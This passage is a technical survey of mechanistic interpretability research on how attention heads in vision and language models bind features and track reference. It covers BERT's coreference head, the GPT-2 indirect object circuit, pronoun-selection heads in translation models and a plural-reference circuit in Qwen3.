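A network could know which patches form an object and still lose track of which colour goes with which shape in its summary of the image. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured this binding of features. They describe a scene with two lists. The feature code F states which features are present, such as red or square, and the object code O states which combinations are present, such as a red square. The binding information in a representation Z is the amount by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about O:

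$$I(O;Z)=H(O)-H(O\mid Z)$$

Some of this information may come from the features alone, since a scene without anything red cannot contain a red square. The part that goes beyond the features is

$$I(O;Z\mid F)=I(O;Z)-I(F;Z)$$

Suppose every scene contains either a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle, with equal probability. The features are the same in both cases, so F is certain, but O has one bit of uncertainty. A representation that only lists the features contains zero bits of binding information, while one that also records how they are combined contains one bit.

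The main experiment used generated images with 18 objects each, using 8 possible colours and 8 possible shapes. The object code had 39.9 bits of uncertainty, and the feature code had 7.0. Huang and colleagues trained probes on the final vectors of DINOv2-Large to predict the objects one at a time, and told each probe which of the earlier objects were present. The remaining prediction error, in bits, estimates H(O | Z).

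| Vectors | Probe | Binding information | Share of total | Share beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | Linear | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| [CLS] | Quadratic | 17.9 bits | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| [CLS] | Four-layer network | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patches | Attention with quadratic readout | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The linear probe recovered almost nothing from [CLS] beyond the features. The quadratic probe did nearly as well as a much larger network, so the information is again readable from products of coordinates. Huang and colleagues prove that a probe's error can't be lower than the true uncertainty, so the shares of the total are minimum values. A better probe might find more than half of the information in [CLS], but the small gain from the larger network makes a big increase unlikely. The shares beyond features are not minimum values, because calculating them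 also uses the error of a separate probe for the features, and a weak feature probe makes them too high.

The loss in [CLS] is plausible because averaging patch values over 18 objects can easily mix their colours and shapes, even if the [CLS] map outlines every object perfectly.

The high figure for the patches is less impressive than it looks because the objects do not overlap. A patch on a red square can encode "red" and "square" in one vector, so the probe only has to find that patch. It does this with attention, and the highest attention weight almost always fell on the right object. The image contains all the binding information, and no layer can add to it. The result therefore shows that the patch vectors preserve the combinations in a form a simple probe can read. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the network uses them.

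## The coreference head in BERT

Vision researchers looked for heads that keep the patches of one object together. The best-known search for a comparable head in text predates DINO. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 heads of BERT-base and found that one, head 4 in layer 5, often links a mention to an earlier mention of the same entity. BERT learned this without coreference labels.

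The team treated each head as a classifier that needs no training. For each word, they took the head's prediction to be the other word that receives the most attention. They ignored [CLS] and [SEP], although [SEP] often receives most of a head's attention, and report that this makes little difference to most heads' accuracy.

### Antecedent selection accuracy

The test used CoNLL-2012, a collection of texts in which annotators marked the mentions that corefer. Each mention has a main word, such as "firm" in "the failing firm". (Linguists call this word the head of the phrase, which has nothing to do with attention heads.) Antecedent selection accuracy is the share of mentions whose main word attends most to the main word of one of their antecedents:

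$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{w\neq m}\alpha_{mw}\in A(m)\right]$$

Here M is the set of mentions that have an antecedent, α_mw is the attention from the main word of mention m to word w, and A(m) contains the main words of m's antecedents. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

In the sentence "Ada said the firm would repay her because she had rescued the firm", three mentions have an antecedent. The table compares an invented attention head with two simple rules.

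| Mention | Antecedents | Most attended word | Nearest earlier mention | Nearest mention with the same main word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | Ada | Ada (right) | the firm (wrong) | none (wrong) |
| she | Ada, her | her (right) | her (right) | none (wrong) |
| the firm (second) | the firm (first) | rescued (wrong) | she (wrong) | the firm (right) |

The attention head scores 67%, and each rule scores 33%. A link to any antecedent counts as correct, so the link from "she" to "her" counts even though it doesn't lead directly to Ada.

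Clark and colleagues compared head 5-4 with both of these rules and with two stronger systems, one rule-based and one neural. The rule-based system looks first for a mention with exactly the same words, then for one with the same main word, then for one that agrees in number, gender and person, and finally accepts any mention. The neural system was trained on coreference labels.

| Method | All | Pronouns | Proper names | Other noun phrases |
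|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27% | 29% | 29% | 19% |
| Same main word | 52% | 47% | 67% | 40% |
| Rule-based system | 69% | 70% | 77% | 60% |
| Neural system | 83% | – | – | – |
| Head 5-4 | 65% | 64% | 73% | 58% |

The neural system's score is only roughly comparable, because it was measured on whole documents, with a different way of detecting mentions. Clark and colleagues cut their documents to 128 tokens to save memory, which removes the most distant antecedents.

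The test is also narrower than full coreference resolution. It includes only mentions that have an antecedent, so a head isn't penalized for linking "Ben" to "Ada" when Ben appears for the first time. And it doesn't require the head to find every mention of one person, so in the terms used for vision models, it measures pointing rather than grouping.

### How much repeated words explain

A head that only looked for repeated words could get about 52%, or four fifths of head 5-4's score. If head 5-4 found all of those links, it also found 13 of the other 48 in every 100 mentions, an accuracy of 27% on those. If it missed some repeated words, its accuracy on the rest was higher. We can't tell which from the published scores, but we could by scoring the head only on mentions with no matching antecedent.

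Matching the main word resolves 47% of cases even for pronouns, because a "she" often follows an earlier "she". This links two mentions of the same person without identifying her. The head's biggest advantage over word matching, 18 points, is on noun phrases that are not names. Clark and colleagues suggest that the head can match synonyms there, which would still be a kind of similarity.

Deshpande and Narasimhan (2020), in *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers*, ran the same test on RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but a revised training procedure. With random weights, its best head scored 50% overall (47% for pronouns, 60% for names and 41% for other noun phrases). These scores are close to those for word matching. An untrained network has learned no English, so its best head probably benefits from repeated words having similar input vectors, though the paper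 does not test this.

The best heads of the trained BERT and RoBERTa scored 70% and 74%, so training added at least 20 points. Deshpande and Narasimhan's 70% for BERT is five points above the original 65%, while their rule-based system scored 66%, three points below the original 69%. Whether BERT's best head beats hand-written rules therefore depends on details of the set-up.

In an older dataset, repeated words don't help identify who a pronoun refers to. For *Mind the GAP*, Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) collected 8,908 pronoun-name pairs from Wikipedia. Each passage has a pronoun and two differently named people of the same gender, so neither spelling nor gender shows which person the pronoun refers to. The team tested the encoder of a transformer trained to translate English into German. For each of its 48 heads, they chose the name that attended most to the pronoun. The name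 often comes before the pronoun, so this attention can run forwards in the text, which is not possible in a GPT-type model.

When the easy clues are gone, attention gives a real but weak signal of coreference. The scores are F1 values, which combine the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of true links found. Of the 48 heads, 45 scored between 43.8 and 48.0. The best two, in the fourth and sixth of six layers, scored 55.0 and 52.9. When only the two names were candidates, the best head scored 58.1, compared with 49.0 for random choice and 69.2 for a rule that picks the name with the same grammatical role as the pronoun.

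Webster and colleagues also noticed that different trained models had the signal in different heads. "Head 5-4" therefore identifies where the behaviour occurs in one trained network, and another network with the same design may have it in a different head or spread over several. Clark and colleagues did not test BERT's head on these passages, where it might do better than the heads Webster and colleagues studied.

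### A house and its basement

When a text mentions a house and then "the basement", the reader understands that the basement belongs to that house, although the two phrases refer to different things. Linguists call this relation bridging. Unlike coreference, it is not an equivalence relation, since a basement and a kitchen can both belong to the same house without being the same thing.

Pandit and Hou (2021), in *Probing for Bridging Inference in Transformer Language Models*, looked for bridging in BERT's heads. For each link, they measured how much attention the main word of the later phrase gave to its antecedent, relative to its attention to all words. They also measured the reverse direction. The last layers had the strongest signals. A few heads were consistent across distances, with one each in layers 5, 9 and 11 and three in layer 12.

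Head 5-4 is not on that list. Pandit and Hou describe the signal in the middle layers as weak, except in the first head of layer 5. If both studies number the heads the same way, BERT's best coreference head shows little bridging signal, and coreference and bridging depend on partly different heads. But the two studies used different texts and measures. A direct comparison would put "the basement" and "it" after the same mention of a house and measure how strongly head 5-4 attends from each to that mention.

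The bridging heads gave strong attention to pairs with closely related meanings, such as house and basement or disease and infection, but mostly missed the link between "the OPEC total" and the production-sharing "pool", which requires knowledge of the situation. Adding up the attention of all six heads and taking the top candidate gave the right antecedent for 20.15% of 531 phrases. Each phrase had about 22 candidates, so random guessing would be right around 5% of the time.

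The whole network did better, finding 31.64% of the antecedents in the same setting. Pandit and Hou inserted "of" and a mask symbol after the later phrase, as in "the basement of ___", and chose the candidate to which BERT gave the highest probability. In a harder version with more candidates, accuracy was 26.36% with the surrounding sentences and 17.20% with the phrase alone. Much of the success therefore comes from general knowledge, such as that houses have basements, rather than from tracking a particular house through the text.

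Bridging complicates the comparison with vision. Singal's probe grouped a mug's handle with the rest of the mug. Grouping text the same way would put "the house" and "the basement" in one set, which is an error in coreference. A head that groups the patches of a house therefore relates parts to wholes, and its nearest equivalent in text may be a bridging head. But the likeness is limited, because patches don't refer to things as phrases do. Two patches of one wall are pieces of the same object, while "Ada" and "she" each refer to the whole person.

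### Good language models without a coreference head

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a head might find antecedents but contribute little to BERT's predictions. They studied what the heads had learned and did not remove head 5-4 to see how the model's predictions would change.

Deshpande and Narasimhan approached the question from the other side, by training models whose heads had another pattern to follow. Their guided models learn to predict hidden words as usual, but an extra loss pushes chosen heads towards fixed patterns, such as attending to the next, previous or first token. If H is a head's table of attention weights and P is the target pattern, the total loss is

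$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden words}}+\alpha_t\sum_{\text{guided heads}}\lVert H-P\rVert_F^2$$

The last term is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables, and α_t falls to zero over training. The team trained 12-layer RoBERTa models on English Wikipedia and tested the models' best heads on CoNLL-2012 and on invented sentences with a distractor.

| Model | Loss on hidden words | Best head, CoNLL-2012 | Best head, invented sentences |
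|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.47 | 68% | 87% |
| Half the heads guided | 2.29 | 28% | 84% |
| All heads guided | 2.31 | 21% | 0% |

A drop in loss from 2.47 to 2.29 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct word rises from about 8.5% to 10.1%. The guided models were therefore better language models, and they also matched or slightly beat the ordinary model on three English comprehension tasks. However, their best heads did worse on CoNLL-2012 than the best head of an untrained network.

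This shows that a model can predict words well without one clearly visible coreference head, but not that it can do without coreference. Most hidden words don't depend on who "she" is, and Deshpande and Narasimhan did not test whether the guided models resolve pronouns correctly. The accuracy measure also counts only the most attended word, so a head that always gives "Ada" its second-largest weight scores zero, even though several such heads together could still pass on the information.

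The losses are also hard to compare because guidance made training faster and the models trained for at most four days, so the ordinary model may have been further from its best performance. The half-guided model still had a head that was right 84% of the time on the invented sentences, and only the fully guided model lacked a good head on both tests.

### Forcing attention onto the antecedent

Translation is a more direct test because the right pronoun can depend on the antecedent. English "it" becomes "er" in German if it refers to a key and "sie" if it refers to a map, because the German nouns differ in gender. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) gave models several translations that differed only in the pronoun and measured how often the models scored the correct one highest.

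They then changed the attention on one link at a time. To give a single antecedent token a weight of C, they replaced its raw score with

$$\tilde h=\log\!\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\sum_{k\neq\text{antecedent}}e^{h_k}\right)$$

where the h_k are the raw scores of the other tokens. If the exponentials of those scores add up to 4, a weight of 0.99 requires a score of log(99 × 4), or about 5.98. The softmax then gives the antecedent 396/(396 + 4) = 0.99, and the other tokens share the rest in their original proportions. This intervention is more specific than removing the whole head.

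The strongest effect was in a small English-German model, in a head in the last layer of the decoder, the half of the model that writes the translation. The head attends from the pronoun to the position where the model produced the German antecedent. Lowering that weight to 0.01 cost more than 10 points of accuracy. Raising it to 0.99 helped, and so did training only this head's query and key matrices to attend more strongly:

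| Earlier sentences provided | Unchanged | Weight set to 0.99 | Head trained to attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 87.2% | 86.4% |
| One | 78.4% | 83.5% | 82.1% |
| Three | 79.1% | 86.3% | 82.0% |

The first row includes only examples with the antecedent in the same sentence. Overall translation quality barely changed after the extra training.

The closest counterparts to BERT's head are the encoder heads that link an English pronoun to its English antecedent. In the small model, one such head attended strongly to the antecedent, and lowering its weight reduced accuracy. In a larger multilingual model, Mąka and colleagues found one such head for German and several for French, but changing their weights made no measurable difference. Other heads may have supplied the same information, or these heads may serve another purpose.

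By contrast, some heads normally paid little attention to the antecedent, but forcing them to attend to it improved accuracy by 2 to 3 points. This is possible because different matrices control where a head attends and what it copies, so a head can copy something useful from the antecedent even if its queries rarely match the antecedent's key. The gain measures what the head could contribute, but is weak evidence about its normal role.

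Even the strongest result doesn't establish that a head tracks identity, because the model needs only the gender of the German noun to choose between "er" and "sie". A head that copied only the gender could produce all of these effects.

### Removing heads from current models

Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, ran a related test on three GPT-type models tuned for translation. In one test sentence, a cook makes soup for a housekeeper "because she helped clean the room", and the paired sentence has "he" instead. In Italian, the article before "housekeeper" must match the pronoun's gender. The team ranked all heads by how much they attend to the pronoun when the model writes the article and noun, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero. The table shows how often an initially correct article switched to the wrong gender.

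| Model, English to Italian | Heads removed | Switched with "she" | Switched with "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4 of 1,024 | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| GemmaX2 | 12 of 672 | 49.6% | 8.2% |
| TowerPlus | 7 of 672 | 27.2% | 0.6% |

French and Spanish gave similar results. Removing up to 20 random heads changed almost nothing. In these models, high attention to the pronoun was a good indicator of which heads matter, at least for feminine forms.

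Manna and colleagues suggest that the heads correct a masculine default. When the source sentence gives no gender, the three models choose masculine forms in 69% to 93% of cases. But the default could also produce the whole asymmetry even if the heads carry "he" and "she" equally well, because removing them leaves the model with its default, which is right for "he". The experiment measures only the article of the person the pronoun refers to, so a head that made every profession in the sentence feminine after "she" would pass. The test should also check that the cook's article stays the same.

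*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating reference from repetition. Its texts introduce a technician as "he", then a customer as "she", and then require a pronoun for the technician. The team looked for heads that carry the technician's pronoun and heads that copy the most recent pronoun, and tested them on 50 new examples.

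Removing 11 heads of the first kind lowered the accuracy of OLMo-7B from 0.80 to 0.16, while removing 11 random heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing 29 such heads lowered accuracy from 0.88 to 0.30. But the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 1.00 to 0.96, no more than when random heads were removed. Copying the latest pronoun generally involved many heads with small effects, but in Qwen, removing a single copying head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90 on texts designed to reveal such copying. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the two routes compete.

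However, the texts repeat the word "technician", so a head could find the earlier mention by its spelling and lead the model to the pronoun that followed it, without representing the person. Calling the technician "the repairer" in the last sentence would show whether the same 11 heads still matter.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) uses experiments with GPT-2 to propose a standard for judging such results. The standard requires controls on data not used to choose the heads, and the paper notes that accuracy near its ceiling can hide changes in a model's confidence. Trinley and colleagues used new examples, whereas Manna and colleagues appear to have ranked and removed heads on the same sentences. This is less of a problem because they ranked the heads by attention, not by the effect of removing them. The ceiling might explain Llama's small drop from a perfect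 score, but its heads also had little effect on the pronoun's log-probability, so a route spread over many heads is more likely.

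## Heads that choose a pronoun or a name in GPT-type models

A closely studied set of heads in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, also starts by finding an earlier mention by its spelling. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how the model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Researchers call a set of components that work together on such a task a circuit.

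The team generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates and 100 first names. They measured the logit difference, the log-probability of "Mary" minus that of "John". It averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences. A model could do this by listing the names so far, crossing out any that occur twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 heads carry out roughly this procedure.

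### From the repeated name to the answer

The table shows what the main types of head do in the example sentence.

| Type of head | Token that reads | Token it attends to | What the head contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | where the first "John" is |
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | that "John" came just before |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | where the first "John" is |
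| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | a signal to avoid "John" |
| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher score for "Mary" |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. They replaced one head's output with the same head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to a chosen target, such as the final scores or another head's queries. If the logit difference fell sharply, that route mattered.

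The three heads with the largest positive effect on the final scores were name movers in layers 9 and 10. On average, 0.59 of their attention from the last token went to "Mary". To test whether these heads copy whatever name they attend to, the team passed single names through each head's value and output matrices. The same name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

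Four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) of the last clause. These heads attend from the last token to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51 and add a signal to the last token's vector, from which the name movers compute their queries. When the team patched the path from all four heads to these queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

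The S-inhibition heads depend on what earlier heads have written at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend directly from there to the first "John". They also find repeats in sequences of random tokens, so they don't depend on grammar or meaning. Induction heads detect the repeat indirectly. A previous-token head has already marked "went" as the word after "John", and the induction head at the second "John" uses that mark to attend to "went".

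Indirect object identification needs more than one step because information about which name to avoid must reach the last token before a head can choose between the two. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports that a toy model with one layer and one head gave each name a probability of about 0.5. Such a model computes the last token's query before that token has received any information about the names.

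### A signal about position

An S-inhibition head could steer the name movers away from the word "John", or away from the position where "John" first occurred. To separate these two effects, Wang and colleagues took the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads on a modified sentence and inserted them into the model's run on the original sentence. The table shows the resulting logit difference, where a negative value means that the model now gives "John" the higher logit.

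| Repeated name in the modified sentence | First mention in its original place | First mention in the other name's place |
|---|---|---|
| "John" | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both kinds of information matter, but position matters more. In the middle row, the modified sentence contains neither Mary nor John, yet activations taken from it still determine which of the two names the model prefers. This is close to the transfer test that every head in Quirke's study failed, and is much stronger evidence than an attention map. But the transferred information is a pointer to a place in the text, which need not include any record of who John is.

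In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined the pointer using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. The features that mattered at the second "John" marked it as a repeated word and indicated whether its first occurrence came before or after "and". This is more specific to these sentences than the distance between the two mentions of "John", which Wang and colleagues had expected the pointer to encode.

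They checked this without the autoencoder by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from other sentences. Those sentences had different names, and filler text before the names and between the two mentions. As long as the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and", 93% of the logit difference remained. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", 43% remained. The signal to avoid "John" therefore depends more on the name coming after "and" than on which name it is.

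*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) adds a matching result for the keys. In a sentence that begins "When John and Mary", a feature for an entity that follows another entity provides the key that the name movers use to find "Mary". Wang and colleagues had assumed that the keys held little task-specific information.

### Later tests of the circuit

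The original evidence that the 26 heads are enough was that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when everything outside it was replaced with average activations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that this figure depends heavily on how it is measured. When they cut individual connections between components instead of replacing whole outputs, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did.

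The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, while the circuit has 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 80%, but averaging the two ratios, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Miller and colleagues found that the ratio varies widely between real sentences too, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

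A more serious problem arises when both names occur twice, for example after inserting "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", because a procedure that eliminates every repeated name would have none left. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23% of such sentences, compared with 0.7% of the ordinary ones. Adding a third "John" instead of a second "Mary" did not hurt performance, so the extra errors came from repeating Mary's name.

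Even so, the model was usually right. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured an average logit difference of 2.12 on similar sentences, which corresponds to a probability of about 89% for "Mary" over "John". The circuit on its own scored even higher:

| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Circuit alone |
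|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 |

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's advantage to how the circuit was tested. Isolating it removes every route into the duplicate-token heads except the one from the second "John", so the test marks "John" as the name to avoid, whatever else the sentence contains. In the full model, an important S-inhibition head splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

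When the team searched for new circuits on these sentences, they found all the same heads, plus some additional connections. So the heads are more flexible than the three-step procedure, but it is still unclear how the full model produces "Mary". In all these sentences, "John" is the final name before the blank, so a tendency to avoid the most recent name would also give the right answer.

Other studies question whether the heads' roles have much to do with indirect objects. Wang and colleagues found two "negative name movers" that attend to "Mary" and lower its score, and they guessed that this protects the model from overconfidence. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) reports that one of these heads does the same to any word the model is about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", and the head attends to it and lowers its score,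 which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

It also helps explain why the logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers. Some other heads started to copy "Mary" in their place, and the negative heads had less copying to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads.

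Kissane and colleagues examined the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and found only 14 heads whose features were all closely related. They estimate that about 90% of the heads have at least two different jobs. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) studied the larger GPT-2 medium and concluded that part of the model's indirect object circuit is a general routine for copying one item from a list of options.

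The list of 26 heads may not be unique either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task in five other models. The circuits contained different connections, but most shared a core that recovered at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model. The paper also cites work in which circuits for individual indirect-object sentences fall into several families.

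### Repetition without reference

The indirect object circuit finds Mary by elimination. She is mentioned only once before the blank, so the only coreferring pair is "John" and "John". The duplicate-token heads match these two tokens because they are identical.

The tests described above all repeat the name. Replacing the second "John" with "he" would separate the effect of repetition from that of reference. A reader of "When Mary and John went to the store, he gave a drink to" still expects "Mary", but a duplicate-token head has no repeated name to detect. If the S-inhibition heads still steered the name movers away from "John", they would have to be using information about whom "he" refers to.

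Choosing a pronoun does not guarantee that a model tracks reference either. Trinley and colleagues, whose head ablations appeared in the previous section, also asked which kinds of information determine whether a model writes "he", "she" or "they" for a technician. They considered the pronoun the text gave the technician, the most recent pronoun, and the pronoun stereotypically associated with technicians. For each, they trained a rotation of the model's vectors to isolate the part that carries it, then swapped that part between two texts. All three swaps could change the predicted pronoun, though how reliably varied by model. The parts for the given pronoun and the stereotype overlapped, while the part for recency was more distinct.

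They then combined the three candidates in a simple model. If g, r and s are the pronouns that the text, recency and stereotype predict, the score of pronoun a is

$$w_G\,\mathbf{1}[a=g]+w_R[r]\,\mathbf{1}[a=r]+w_S[s]\,\mathbf{1}[a=s]$$

where 1[·] again marks whether the condition holds. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the combined model matched ten language models at 0.915 to 0.995. In Qwen2.5-7B, dropping the given pronoun left the score at 0.915, whereas dropping both recency and stereotype lowered it to 0.700. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype.

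That comparison is uneven, because recency and stereotype each have three adjustable weights, one per pronoun, while the given pronoun has only one. High scores are also easy to get on this scale, since stereotype alone scores 0.870 in the same model. But the result suggests another interpretation of the earlier ablations. In the paper's example for the heads that carry the technician's pronoun, the right answer, "he", is also the stereotypical one, so heads that only supplied the stereotype would pass that test too.

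### "Mary and her sister" or "Mary and her bike"

*A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) tests Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 28 layers of 16 heads each, on a choice between "them" and "her" that neither spelling nor gender can settle. After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", the model can write "them" for both women or "her" for one. If the phrase is "Mary and her bike", "them" sounds wrong because people don't wave at bikes.

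The team generated 300 prompts of each kind, all of equal length. They varied the genders at random and chose verbs that fit people but not objects. For the patching experiments, they kept only the prompts with two people for which the model predicted a plural pronoun.

A separate analysis of about 350 prompts measured how wording affects this choice. The values below, calculated from the fitted regression, are the probability of the plural pronoun minus the probability of the singular one. The two people in each pair differ in gender.

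| Second member of the phrase | Joined by "and" | Joined by "with" |
|---|---|---|
| Another name ("David") | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| A relative ("her brother") | 0.13 | −0.46 |
| An object ("her bike") | −0.53 | −0.63 |

The model thus prefers "them" when the two members are similar in kind and joined by "and". People show the same two preferences in experiments on how they read and continue sentences.

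### Three kinds of head

To find the heads responsible for this choice, Dang and colleagues patched activations one at a time from the "Mary and her bike" run into the "Mary and her sister" run. They measured the effect as the percentage change in the probability of the plural pronoun, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.45 counts as −25%. In a second test, they took the replacement activations from a prompt that used "with" instead of "and". Patching had a considerable effect at only two positions, the last token and the word that differed between the prompts.

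Layer 23 was the only layer whose attention directly affected the output. Within it, heads 12 and 13 (L23H12 and L23H13) had the strongest effects, and Dang and colleagues call them pronoun selection heads. From the last token, "at", L23H12 attends mostly to "Mary" and "sister", with more weight on "sister". In the bike prompts, it attends to "Mary". L23H13 also attends to both people and links "and" to "Mary".

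Across prompts, the more these heads attended to the second member relative to the first, the more the model favoured the plural pronoun (correlations of 0.78 and 0.77). However, the calculation pools the sister and bike prompts, which were designed to differ in both attention and pronoun choice. That difference could produce a high correlation even if the two were unrelated within each set. Separate correlations for each set would be more informative.

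Dang and colleagues next patched the selection heads' queries, keys and values separately. Replacing the keys and values at "sister" with those from "bike" sharply lowered the probability of the plural pronoun, while replacing the query at the last token had no effect. The last token's query seems to play the same role in both prompts, with the difference coming from the keys and values at the second member of the phrase. In the indirect object circuit, by contrast, S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries.

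Part of this contrast comes from the prompts, which vary the second member. Its key and value are bound to differ between "sister" and "bike", if only because one is a person. The query may also have had no effect because, in Qwen3-1.7B, every two heads share one set of keys and values but have separate queries. If the numbering follows the usual convention, L23H12 and L23H13 are such a pair. Patching their keys and values would then alter both heads, but if only one query were patched, the other head could still compensate.

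To find out where the selection heads get their information, the team looked for earlier heads that affect their value at the second member. Several in layers 15 to 21 did so, and L17H9 had the strongest effect. From "at", its attention covers a different stretch of text in each type of prompt:

| Phrase | Tokens to which L17H9 attends |
|---|---|
| "Mary and her sister" | the whole phrase, with slightly more weight on "and" and "sister" |
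| "Mary and her bike" | "Mary and her" |
| "Mary with her sister" | "Mary with" |

Dang and colleagues therefore call L17H9 a plurality formation head and suggest that it represents the two people as one plural entity.

The third kind of head, L13H6, links pronouns to their antecedents like BERT's coreference head, but only to earlier words. In the example prompt, "he" attends to "John" and "her" to "Mary". When the team added "them" to the end of the prompt, "them" attended to all of "Mary and her sister", again with most weight on "and" and "sister". They report that the head affects around 25% of the probability difference, but suspect that it records who is who without directly choosing the next pronoun. The evidence that it tracks reference consists of attention maps for these templates, where "he" always refers to the subject. A test like the one Clark and colleagues ran on BERT would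 show whether it also works in ordinary texts.

The attention patterns recurred with a second sentence template, in the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and in GPT-2 medium, which is from a different model family. For GPT-2 medium, however, the published maps show only selection and formation heads, with no counterpart to L13H6.

### Whether L17H9 groups people as vision models group patches

L17H9 is a good candidate for the closest language equivalent of a head that gathers the parts of an object. Most coreference heads link mentions of the same entity, but L17H9 attends to mentions of two different people and seems to treat them as one unit.

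The changes in the head's attention also suggest that it does more than detect noun phrases. "Mary and her sister" and "Mary and her bike" have the same grammatical structure, but only the first gets attention over its full length. A preference for people can't explain everything either, because "sister" gets almost no attention in "Mary with her sister". The head therefore responds to a combination of meaning and wording that affects whether two people count as a group. Words within the phrase also seem to be linked, since "and" attends to "Mary" in this head but "with" does not.

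But like DINO's [CLS] maps, the main evidence comes from the attention of a single token, here "at", so it cannot show which people belong together.

It is also unclear whether this attention affects the pronoun. When L17H9 attends from "at", it adds what it reads to the vector for "at", which can influence the selection heads through their query, but patching that query had no effect. The pronoun was instead affected through the vector for "sister". What L17H9 adds to that vector depends on where "sister" attends, which cannot include the later words "he waved at". Showing that the head forms a group would require evidence that "sister" reads from "Mary" when "them" is appropriate and not otherwise, and that blocking this link lowers the probability of "them".

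The relation also differs from the equivalence relation between patches of one object. "Them" does not corefer with "Mary", who is only a member of the group. The same text can later use "they" for Mary and John, so groups of people can overlap, unlike the classes of an equivalence relation.

A closer match to parts of an object would be a text in which someone couples an engine to a boxcar and then sends "it" to another town. The singular pronoun refers to the new whole that the engine and boxcar form. Dang and colleagues mention such cases but leave them out of their circuit study. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, tests how language models interpret such wholes, as well as plurals whose antecedents are in separate phrases. It examines only the models' answers, which depended strongly on the wording of the question.

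Plurals whose antecedents are separated in the text would be a particularly useful test for L17H9. The existing prompts always mention the two people side by side, so they can't distinguish a head that covers a continuous stretch of text from one that collects the members of a group. In a prompt where John saw Mary at the station and met her sister an hour later, a grouping head should still pick out both women while skipping most of the words in between.

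### Reference or grammatical number

Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts are synthetic and include only phrases with two conjoined members. They also did not study the layers between the attention layers in detail, although patching one of these layers late in the network strongly affected the choice of pronoun. They say it remains uncertain whether the circuit is specific to coreference.

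The model can choose "them" over "her" by knowing only that a plural is needed, so this choice alone doesn't show that the heads track whom the pronoun refers to. One could test this with a prompt that calls for a verb instead, such as "John thinks that Mary and her sister", where the next verb should be plural but the model has no pronoun to choose. If patching L17H9 and the selection heads changed "are" to "is" as easily as it changes "them" to "her", the heads would be carrying grammatical number.

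GPT-2 medium allows another check because it has both a version of the plural circuit and the general routine for copying from a list. Dang and colleagues compare their selection heads to name movers, but nobody has yet reported whether they are the same heads. If they are, selecting an antecedent may be one use of a more general ability to pick items from the preceding text.

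## How language models keep track of which entity is which

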